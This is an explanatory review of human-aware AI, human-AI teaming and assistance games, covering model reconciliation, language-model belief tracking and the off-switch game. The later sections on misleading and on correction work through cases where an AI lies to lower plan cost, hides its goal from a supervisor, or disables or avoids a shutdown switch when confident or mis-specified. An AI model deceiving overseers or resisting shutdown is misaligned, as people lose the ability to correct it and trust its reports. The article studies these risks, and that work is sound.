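# Human-aware AI and human-AI collaboration: aims, evidence and relation to AI safety

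## What human-aware AI, human augmentation and human-AI teaming aim at

Human-AI collaboration is the study and design of AI systems that work with people. It is usually contrasted with automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person. Three research programmes cover most of the field. Human-aware AI takes into account what the people around it know, want and expect, including what they expect of the AI. Human augmentation extends what a person can do, with the person still doing or directing the work. In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems pursue a shared goal through tasks that depend on each other.

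Researchers in all three programmes want to improve the results of the work. Many also hope that AI built to work with people will be safer and will stay under human control. That hope is harder to assess, partly because researchers use terms inconsistently. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a preprint review of sixty years of work, found that authors often use "augmented intelligence" and "symbiotic intelligence" interchangeably, while others insist on distinguishing such terms. Tong thinks this inconsistency affects what engineers build, because a team that believes it is making a tool will prioritise human control and explanation, while a team that believes it is making a partner may prioritise the AI's autonomy.

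### A radiologist and an image-reading system

Suppose a hospital employs a radiologist to read chest scans, and buys a system that marks possible tumours on them. If the hospital simply automated the work, the system would write the reports and no radiologist would look at the scans. The hospital would consider that a success if the reports were as accurate as the radiologist's and cost less.

An augmentation project would give the radiologist better tools, such as software that lines up this year's scan with last year's, measures a nodule precisely, or retrieves similar past cases. She would still read every scan and sign every report. The project succeeds if she finds more tumours than before, or reads scans faster without missing any.

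A human-aware project would start from what she believes. Say she thinks the system checks the whole image, when its makers trained it only on lungs. She sees no mark on the spine and moves on. A human-aware system would represent that mistaken belief and correct it by noting that it had not examined the spine. It would also take into account why she ordered the scan, and leave an old scar unmarked because she described it herself last year. The project succeeds if the system's behaviour does not mislead her and if, when it surprises her, she gets an explanation that corrects her understanding of it.

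A teaming project would design how the radiologist and the AI system work together. The system sorts the night's scans by urgency, the radiologist reads the most urgent first, and her corrections change the order of the rest, so each depends on the other's work. The hospital would judge the two together by tumours found and days until treatment, and it would have to count anything that goes wrong when a case passes between them.

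One product could belong to all three programmes, because "human-aware" describes the machine, "augmentation" describes a purpose, and "teaming" describes how the work is arranged. A product can also fit one label but not another. For example, a magnifying glass augments a radiologist without modelling anything about her, and a driverless car that predicts what a pedestrian will do next is human-aware even though it has replaced its driver. A system can therefore be human-aware without keeping a person in the job, let alone in control.

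Human-aware AI is also the hardest of the three to define. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes it as goal-directed autonomous systems that can interact, collaborate and team with people effectively. This description covers what such systems should achieve but not how to recognise one. *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (Freedman, 2022) criticises the texts introducing the idea for lacking a formal definition, and tries out a simple test. If a system takes people into account, there should be at least one pair of people for whom it gives different answers to the same task inputs.

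The test can be wrong in both directions. A random number generator will probably pass it, though it uses no information about anyone. A system that considers each person at length but always concludes that it must not harm them would fail, because it gives everyone the same answer, although Freedman thinks it is likely human-aware. Freedman concludes that what happens inside the system matters as much as its inputs and outputs. Watching the image reader at work may therefore not be enough for the hospital to establish whether it models the radiologist at all.

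### How the aim took shape

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960, when computers could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated. As Tong summarises the paper, Licklider wanted machines to help people formulate the problems too, and to help make decisions as a situation unfolded. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine preparatory work.

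Licklider compared the computer to a colleague, and Tong takes this to mean a co-equal partnership. Licklider's division of labour suggests a less equal one, since the person makes every decision about the direction of the work. Two years after Licklider, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed the rival view, in which the computer is part of a system for raising human capability.

Barbara Grosz's 1994 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was about collaborative systems. Freedman dates the label "human-aware AI" to the 2016 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which made it the special theme, though researchers in human-robot interaction had worked on the same problems for years. The conference's tagline was "why intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it?" Subbarao Kambhampati,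 a planning researcher at Arizona State University, chaired the programme that year and took up the theme in his 2018 AAAI presidential address.

Kambhampati complained that AI had always swung between augmenting people and replacing them, and had given much less attention to working with them. Its famous successes, he said, either operated far away from people, like the rovers on Mars, or competed against them, like the programs that beat champions at chess, Go and poker. A few celebrated systems are thin evidence about a whole field, and he named exceptions himself, among them tutoring software and social robots. He explained the neglect by saying that researchers worried that including a person in the system would be a kind of cheating, as with the eighteenth-century chess automaton that had a human player hidden inside. Much of the early work did use people to make up for what the program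 could not do, which in his phrase required humans to be "AI-aware".

Kambhampati based his remedy on human teamwork. People who share a task form rough models of each other's goals and abilities, and he argued that an AI system needs such a model of its human partner, plus a model of what the partner believes about the system.

In his slides for the address, which have the same title as the article, Kambhampati reported some supporting evidence. Fifty pairs of people did a simulated search-and-rescue task in Minecraft, with one member of each pair playing the robot. Restricting the "robot" player's language hurt the pair's performance. When that player did not know what difficulties the operator faced, the operator reported a heavier workload. Because a person played the robot, the experiment is evidence about what helps human partners. It does not show whether a machine with an imperfect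 model of its operator would reduce the operator's workload in the same way.

### National research plans

"Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration" was Strategy 2 in the US national AI research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023, issued by three successive administrations. The first plan had seven strategic areas. The most recent plan is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

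Strategy 2 is broader than its title. It carries over from the 2016 plan a list of three roles for AI in a team:

- The AI works alongside the person on supporting tasks, such as helping with memory or prediction.
- The AI steps in when the person is overloaded, as a ground proximity warning system does in an aircraft.
- The AI acts in lieu of the person, where people have very limited abilities or a response must come very fast.

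Acting in lieu of a person is automation. The Council had reasons for including it, since a team may well hand some tasks entirely to a machine, but as a result, money for "human-AI collaboration" could also pay for work that removes people from a task.

The Council wanted AI systems to go beyond these roles and become teammates. Such systems would have to adapt to the state of their human partners and anticipate their abilities and intentions, so this version of teaming needs human-aware AI as a component. (The US National Academies have also taken up the dispute over whether an AI can be a teammate at all.) The Council said it was "unclear" how relevant the large body of research on human teams is to human-AI teams. It called making a team significantly better than its members a "grand multidisciplinary challenge".

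There was no sign of a successor to the 2023 plan by October 2026. In April 2025 NITRD, the federal coordination office for computing research, asked the public how to rewrite that plan to secure American leadership in AI. That July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan. A year later Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy still owed an AI plan, presumably this one. The White House news list for that office shows no such plan from May to October 2026.

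The Action Plan is not a replacement. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI, Quantum, and Security Top OSTP's Research Priorities* reports a further hint about priorities, a memo that directs AI research money towards architecture, efficiency, interpretability and security. It is unclear whether human-AI collaboration will keep its place in the next plan.

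### Two meanings of safety

When researchers say that collaboration makes AI safer, they may mean that a person and an AI working together make fewer harmful errors. For example, a radiologist using an AI system might miss fewer tumours, or a pilot might hear a warning and pull up. Or they may mean that people can still direct, correct and stop AI systems, including systems more capable than themselves.

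Safety in the sense of fewer errors and safety in the sense of human control can vary separately. Suppose an image reader becomes so accurate that the radiologist approves every report unread, and the hospital can no longer run the department without it. Patients suffer fewer errors than ever, but nobody is in a position to overrule the system. A mediocre image reader that she can consult or switch off as she likes may not reduce her errors at all, yet she has complete control over it. Control hardly matters for software that only marks scans, provided that she can still read them unaided. It matters a great deal for a system that acts on its own, quickly and in many places.

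Researchers switch between the two meanings without saying so. Kambhampati opens with the public fear that AI agents will turn on us, and replies that researchers have a duty to design agents that get along with us. He then describes work on shared tasks in which, for example, a search robot takes the route its commander expects or explains why it took another. Such a robot is easier to work with, but that does not show that the commander could stop a much more capable system whose goals conflicted with hers.

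He also acknowledges that a system that models what a person believes can use that model to deceive them. His example is a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. That user might suffer less harm (the first sense of safety) but lose some control (the second).

The US plan has a similar ambiguity. The National Science and Technology Council gives the safety and security of AI systems a separate heading, Strategy 4, which covers testing, verification and protection against attack. Under Strategy 2, it asks for research on "human oversight, accountability, and control" in the same sentence as research on collaboration and decision-making, as if progress on one would bring progress on the other. That may be true, but it needs evidence, and a study of error rates in a shared task is not enough on its own to show it.

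### "Human in the loop"

Much of the confidence that collaboration preserves human control rests on the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase means that a person takes part somewhere in a system's operation, but it does not specify where or with what power. In early planning software, people adjusted the program's search by hand because it did not work well enough without them. In machine learning, as Tong describes the usage, people give feedback that developers use to evaluate and improve a model. In policy, the phrase usually means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect, or can veto it. A radiologist who labelled training images was in the loop in the machine-learning sense but has no say over what the finished system does to a patient.

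A person in the loop may have a veto and still control very little. To have real control, she needs enough information to notice that something is wrong, enough skill and time to work out what, the authority to say no, and a system that stops when she does. If the image reader sorts the scans and she never reaches the bottom of the pile, her veto covers only the cases it placed near the top. In a reactor control room, one of the Council's examples of where AI might act in place of a person, events can move faster than anyone could review them.

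The Council similarly reported in 2023 that early research had shown that relying on a human in the loop does not reliably catch errors or ensure sound decisions, though it can make a system seem more robust or fair. That impression is also dangerous, because a hospital that believes its radiologist is checking the system has less reason to check it in other ways.

The hospital cannot tell from an approval log how much control she has. If she has approved every report for a year, the system may have been right every time, or she may have stopped looking. To find out, the hospital would have to slip in some scans with known errors and check whether she catches them and whether her corrections change the report that reaches the patient.

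## Human-aware AI: planning with a model of what people expect

Kambhampati called for models of people, and his group builds them into automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program needs a model of its task, which lists the facts of the situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, requirements and effects. When two parties have different models, one can mistake the other's good plan for an error.

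The group therefore has the AI plan with three models, here called A, P and B:

- A is the AI's own model of its goals, its abilities and the situation.
- P is the AI's estimate of the person's model, meaning what she wants, knows and can do.
- B is the AI's estimate of the person's model of the AI, meaning what she thinks it wants, knows and can do.

A conventional planner uses only A. With P, a system can also help without being asked. Kambhampati gives two forms of this help: helping a person complete her goal and avoiding resources she is about to need. With B, a system can behave as she expects or explain why it didn't. In the hospital example, the radiologist's reason for ordering the scan belongs in P, and her mistaken belief that the image reader checks the spine belongs in B.

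### Doing what the person expects

Explicable behaviour is behaviour close to what the observing person expects of the AI. To produce it, the planner looks for the plan π that minimises

cost of π in A + α × distance between π and the expected plan

where the expected plan is the one B predicts, and α is a weight. If α is zero, the planner ignores the person. If α is very large, it does what she expects at almost any price. The planner can compute the distance directly by comparing the two plans, or engineers can train a labelling function that estimates how far a given behaviour is from what people expect.

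*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), part of the group's experimental work, defines explicability slightly differently. A plan is explicable if its cost, calculated in B, is about as low as that of the best plan in B. A route that the person never thought of is therefore explicable, as long as it looks to her about as short as the one she had in mind.

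### Explaining by correcting beliefs

Sometimes the plan a person expects is impractical or impossible. The AI can then keep its own plan and change the person's expectations. Kambhampati's group calls this model reconciliation, and defines an explanation as the smallest set of corrections to B that makes the AI's plan the best one under B. Sending the person all of A would take a long time, and understanding it would take even longer. So the program searches for the smallest set by changing B one item at a time to match A, for example by adding a missing requirement for an action or deleting a false one, and checking whether the AI's plan is now the best one.

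Suppose a commander's map shows a short corridor as open and a door on the longer route as locked. In fact rubble blocks the corridor, the door is open, and a staircase elsewhere has collapsed. The robot plans to go through the door. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish several explanations it could give:

- It could report all three differences, which is complete but includes a staircase that has nothing to do with the plan.
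- It could report only what concerns the actions in the plan, namely that the door is open. The commander then sees that the route is possible but still thinks the corridor would be quicker.
- It could report the door and the corridor, the smallest set that makes the plan look best.

An explanation that corrects only enough to justify today's plan can make yesterday's look wrong, because the commander still lacks the other facts that justified yesterday's plan. The group therefore also defines a kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot has to explain later.

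### A blocked corridor, with numbers

The group's standard example is a search-and-rescue robot inside a damaged building, with a commander outside. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds debris on the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris or go round.

In an example with invented numbers, clearing the expected route costs 16 and the detour costs 12. An unexplained detour carries a penalty of 5, the second term of the formula above, and sending a message to explain the detour costs *m*.

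| What the robot does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Clears the expected route | 16 |
| Takes the detour and says nothing | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Takes the detour and explains | 12 + *m* |

The robot should explain its detour if the message cost *m* is below 4, and clear the route if *m* is above 4. The silent detour is never the best option, because its penalty of 5 exceeds the 4 it saves. If the commander were more relaxed and the penalty were 2, the silent detour would cost 14, so the robot would never clear the route and would explain only if *m* were below 2.

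The robot's choice therefore depends on the penalty and *m*, neither of which it can get from a map. The penalty measures how much an unexpected move bothers this commander. Because she may be directing several teams, *m* has to include the demand on her attention as well as on the radio link. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning the penalty weight from each person's behaviour.

Clearing the route also has a drawback that the sum leaves out. The commander sees the robot arrive by the corridor, as she expected, so she has no reason to revise her expectations and never learns that debris had fallen there. She might want to know that before sending people in.

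### How people handled these explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in two experiments with simulated rescue maps. In the first, 22 people played the robot. Each saw the true map beside a teammate's faulty one and explained twelve plans by marking corrections on the teammate's map. The researchers asked twelve participants to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and most of them marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced the smallest complete explanation. People can evidently find such explanations, but the experiment does not suggest that they prefer them when nobody asks for brevity. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes of their own, some of which compared the plan's cost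 with that of the alternatives.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander over twelve maps. The robot proposed a route, and the participant judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly in the large majority of cases. Participants asked less often when the route was already the best one on their own map, but they still did so about a third of the time. The researchers attributed these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding shortest routes by eye.

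The experiment also measured the trade-off between plan cost and the number of corrections needed to explain the plan. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times as high. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

The results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the conditions favourable. Every plan could be carried out, every explanation was true, and the robot had an exact copy of the participant's map. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The robot never misled them, so the results do not show whether they would have noticed if it had.

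### Where the person's model comes from

Outside a laboratory, the AI isn't given a model of what a person believes. Kambhampati argues that in some jobs the person and the AI start from the same briefing or map, which the AI can take as the person's model until something changes. When the AI knows only part of the model, it can work with a set of complete models, any of which might be the true one. It can also use a set of models to represent several people with different beliefs, and look for an explanation that works for all of them.

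Otherwise the AI has to learn the model from records of past interaction. The learned model can range from a full causal account to bare correlations. A correlational model might predict that a detour will surprise the commander, but it would not identify the belief responsible, which model reconciliation would have to correct.

The AI's own model can be wrong too. Reconciliation moves the person's beliefs towards the AI's, so if the robot has misread its sensors, a successful explanation gives the commander the same false belief. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, point out that the original framework treated the person as a passive observer trying to make sense of the AI's decisions. Their extended version lets the person act and teach, and adds a model of the true task, which neither side knows for certain.

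Zahedi and colleagues also reviewed systems that update a person's own picture of the task, such as software that supports a human planner. All of them, they found, implicitly assume that the AI's estimate of the person is correct. (Assistance games, by contrast, make the AI's uncertainty about what the person wants part of the problem.)

### Do language models keep track of what users believe?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually have no separate list of a user's beliefs for an engineer to inspect. Anything they represent about the user comes from training, so researchers have to test for it. The usual tests come from child psychology. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model has to predict where the character will look for it.

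According to the literature review in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether success on such tasks amounts to a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The review cites a 2024 report by Kosinski that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children, and a 2026 study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew.

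Tracking what the user believes may be harder for a model than tracking what a character in a story believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models scored 80.7% on tasks about a third person's beliefs but 54.4% on first-person ones. Those models are now old. A paper from the same line of work, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models and about 13,000 questions.

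Summaries of the newer paper differ on what went wrong. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that every model systematically failed to *correct* a false belief that a user introduced with "I believe that". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that they failed to *acknowledge* it. These are nearly opposite faults. A model that tells a user she cannot believe something because it is false is right about the fact but fails to recognise that she believes it. Failure to acknowledge fits the earlier findings better, since Suzgun and colleagues reported that models had trouble recognising and affirming personal beliefs, especially false ones.

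Even a model that can identify a belief may not act on it. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but her program is running in a different software environment, so the error will remain if the agent does what she asks. In the framework's terms, the agent needs P here because her mistake is about the task, not the agent.

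Such requests seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues studied real exchanges between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted their actions in only 19.1% of those cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. The 19.1% figure slightly understates how well the agents did, since asking is sometimes the right response.

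Ruan and colleagues then built 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief, and tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models generally gave better solutions when prompted to infer the user's belief first and use it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.04 points on average and Qwen3.8-27B gained 11.61. The prompt may have helped partly by hinting that the user was mistaken. The main automatic judge was Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models tested, but its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.

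A language model also wrote the users' beliefs in those scenarios, and this problem is common in this research. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for instance, describes a way to train "human-aware" language models on simulated users. Each simulated user comes with a written report of its goals, beliefs and trust in the assistant, and of how the assistant's last reply compared with what the user expected. The report is close to a plain-English version of P and B. But *RealCompanion* (2026) objects that a simulated user "wants what it was told to want". A model can therefore learn to read simulated users well without getting better at reading real ones.

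### Reasoning traces as explanations

Many current models write out a chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace does not depend on what its particular reader already believes, so it is not model reconciliation, even though it looks like an explanation. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) illustrate the general point with a physician who explains a diagnosis differently to her patient than to her colleagues.

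Raw reasoning traces seem to be hard for people to follow, even when they are good for training models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on several kinds of trace and showed each kind to 25 people. Traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, but people rated them the least interpretable. On a five-point scale, people rated the mental demand of reading them at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for short traces that a program had generated and verified.

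The way a model's reasoning is presented affects how well people understand and check it. Felder (2025), in *ReTrace*, found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats and planted errors in some of the solutions. Participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time with a format that states a plan first and then carries it out. Yet 26% preferred the plan-first format overall and 22% the plain one, a difference of two people. Each accuracy figure rests on fewer than fifty judgements, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The solutions were only about four steps long, which may be why plain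 reasoning did so much better here than DeepSeek's long traces did with Bhambri's participants.

A more worrying result is that people may not be able to tell when they have understood an AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people felt they understood a model best from an explanation it had no part in writing. The study gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw R1's own trace and found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of responses. Another group saw a justification written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3, and found it helpful in 83.0%.

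The authors conclude that traces and justifications create false trust, but their figures are less clear. Among the answers people accepted, the share that was wrong was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%, against 41.9% with traces). The ratings do show that feeling you have understood an explanation is poor evidence that it is true.

### Using the same models to mislead

Model reconciliation is honest only because it moves the person's beliefs towards A, the model the AI itself uses. Kambhampati notes that the same method can move them towards a different model, which is how the assistant in his diet example would tell white lies.

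The blocked corridor example shows why the method itself can favour lying. Suppose each correction has a cost of 2, and an honest case for the detour takes three of them. Taking the detour and explaining it then costs 12 + 6 = 18, so an honest robot clears the route instead, at a cost of 16. If a single false message, such as a claim that the corridor floor has collapsed, would also make the detour look right, taking the detour and lying costs 12 + 2 = 14. Allowing false messages gives the robot more options without removing any, so it can lower the minimum cost of an explanation but never raise it. Unless its designers rule out lying, a program that minimises cost will therefore lie whenever doing so lowers the total, even though it has no malice and shares the commander's goal.

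A system can also mislead through its actions. Kambhampati's group has a planning method that controls how much an observer can infer from a robot's actions. It can make the robot's goal obvious or deliberately hard to infer. Zahedi and colleagues list uses such as protecting a plan from an adversary, or revealing the robot's intentions to friends but not to adversaries. These uses are reasonable for a security robot, but the mathematics works for any observer, so a robot that can hide its goal from an intruder could also hide it from a supervisor.

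In two 2019 papers, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked whether and when an AI may reasonably lie. One of them, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, studied when people accept such lies. Acceptance would be a weak justification, because a user might agree in advance that her assistant may fib about calories, but she cannot assess a particular lie while she believes it. Sreedharan and colleagues grant that white lies hold human society together, but say it is not clear that we want AI agents to tell them.

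Their main safeguard is that designers should give such systems an overarching goal of beneficence, so that they understand people's values, beliefs and emotions without exploiting them to cause harm. That would exclude a fraudster's chatbot but not the diet assistant, which lies because it is trying to do its user good.

Sreedharan and colleagues also warn of the harm that follows when people mistake a system that is modelling them for a simple tool. They think social media users would be much more guarded if they knew how actively the platforms profile them. This suggests a duty to disclose such modelling, which would put people on their guard but would not help them recognise a lie.

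A stricter rule would allow only corrections that agree with A. An engineer could enforce this in a planning system, because A is an explicit list and a program can check each message against it. A correction based on an unintentional mistake in A would still pass the check. The rule is much harder to apply to a language model, which has no such list. Palod's participants were also most satisfied with the explanation that had the least to do with how the answer came about.

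Palod and colleagues tried showing people arguments both for and against each answer, a remedy that does not depend on the AI's honesty. Participants accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% when they saw only the answer.

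## Assistance games and safety filters: acting while unsure about the person

A planner that uses a model of a person will serve her badly if the model is wrong about her goal. In an assistance game, a formal model of collaboration, the AI shares the person's goal but must learn what that goal is. This gives the AI a reason to accept correction, because her attempt to stop it is evidence that it has misunderstood her. The argument links collaboration directly to human control, but it holds only under conditions that are easily violated.

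### A goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and an AI act in the same environment. The game specifies the possible states, the actions open to each player, how those actions change the state, and a reward function with a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the AI starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step both players see the state and each other's actions. Both receive the same payoff, the person's actual reward, and the best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward.

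In the planning terms used earlier, θ is part of P, the AI's model of the person. But here the AI holds many candidate versions of P and weights each by its probability.

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, has a program watch a person and infer what reward she is maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, which rules out her teaching the robot.

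In one example of a person teaching a robot her preferences, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did that here, the robot would infer that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

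For this to work, she and the robot must read her choice in the same way. The best pair of policies assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the paper concedes is infeasible. A user who doesn't know how the robot will interpret her may simply make two staples.

### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a co-author of this work, has a slogan for why a machine might resist being turned off: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine needs no survival instinct, only a goal that it cannot reach once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a small assistance game. The AI is considering an action whose value to the person is U. She knows U and the AI doesn't. The AI can do one of three things:

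- It can act at once, bypassing her, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the AI off, which is worth 0.

A faultless person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

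In an invented example, an AI is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as switching off. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The AI therefore expects to gain 6 points by leaving its off switch working.

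The gain comes entirely from the information her decision provides about U. A random power cut would provide no such information, so an AI that expected one would do better to prevent it whenever the action looked worth taking.

### Confident AI, fallible people

Now suppose that the AI is more confident and the person makes mistakes. The action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1, so acting at once is worth 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. The person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

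9(1 − *e*) − 1.5*e* = 9 − 10.5*e*

This exceeds 7.5 only if *e* is below 1/7, or about 14%. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives the following results.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

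If the person never made mistakes, the AI would never have a reason to disable the switch, however confident it was. But real people do make mistakes, and the AI tolerates fewer of them as it grows more confident. This is awkward for assistance games, because they reward the AI for learning what the person wants, and that learning weakens its reason to defer to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI is sometimes right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. In their model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a flat error rate is a simplification. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and found that the AI's choice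 depends on just five statistics.

An AI that overrides people only when it calculates that this is better does well if safety means fewer errors, but it is less reassuring if safety means human control. The person's switch works only as long as the AI calculates that it is better to leave it alone, and that calculation depends on the AI's own estimates of U and *e*. An AI that is overconfident, or that overestimates how often people err, will bypass the person when it should have waited.

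Designers could make the AI less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the AI's incentive to defer but, past a point, made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the AI had more actions to choose from, which suggests that the loss will be greatest in complex systems.

The game also assumes that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that an AI with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. The game deducts nothing for asking. In the 0.9 case, asking even a faultless person adds only 1.5 points, so an AI that takes her time into account should not ask if interrupting her would lose more than that.

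### When the AI has the wrong goals in mind

These calculations all assume that the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case where it isn't. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. The person knows which value is correct and recommends an action.

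In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The sign error coincides with the harmful preference in 5% of all cases. These cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add.

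An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that stopping is a mistake under every preference it considers possible, even though her order to stop is evidence about her preferences. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey the order, she can recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9.

Even the hard-coded switch failed once Carey gave the AI a route on which nobody could press it, because the faulty AI took that route. A large reward for shutting down did not help, because the AI then shut itself down even when it was working properly. Compensating the AI for whatever it would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, but not if avoiding it slightly increased its reward.

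The one-in-ten error rate and the loss of 50 are invented, so we can't use the example to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that the earlier guarantee depends on the AI's beliefs about the person being right. Carey explains that the same condition applies to a theorem by Milli and colleagues (2017), which states that an AI does no harm on average by departing from a person's orders. Milli and colleagues proposed a partial check, in which the AI obeys for a fixed number of steps and then tests how well its model predicts the person's orders.

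Carey replies that an AI that can detect some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when its model is wrong in other ways. An AI uncertain about everything that might matter would avoid this problem, but the computation would be intractable. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified piece of code. That seems right for a last resort, though his example shows that the rest of the system must also have no reason to avoid the shutdown switch.

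An AI can be impossible to correct even when the true goal is on its list of possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot will each add one. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

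Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes she is building as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always make this move, and someone who wanted the tall one would make it half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to one third. The robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, so she has no move that prevents the tall shape.

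The proposed remedy is a robot that treats her move as a signal of her goal. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. It then builds what she wants even if it started out almost certain that she wanted the other shape. The proof covers games in which a perfectly rational person can signal each goal with a different move and do no worse at the task. The result has not been shown for messier tasks, and the experiments had no human participants.

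Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot relies too heavily on the person meaning to send a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds more to what she does, however accurate its model of her, which gives her more control over the outcome. This is only partly convincing, because a person who wants the tall shape but doesn't know the code could reasonably start with the side block, and the robot would then build the wide shape. The remedy also doesn't address Carey's sign error.

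### When the person sees less than the AI

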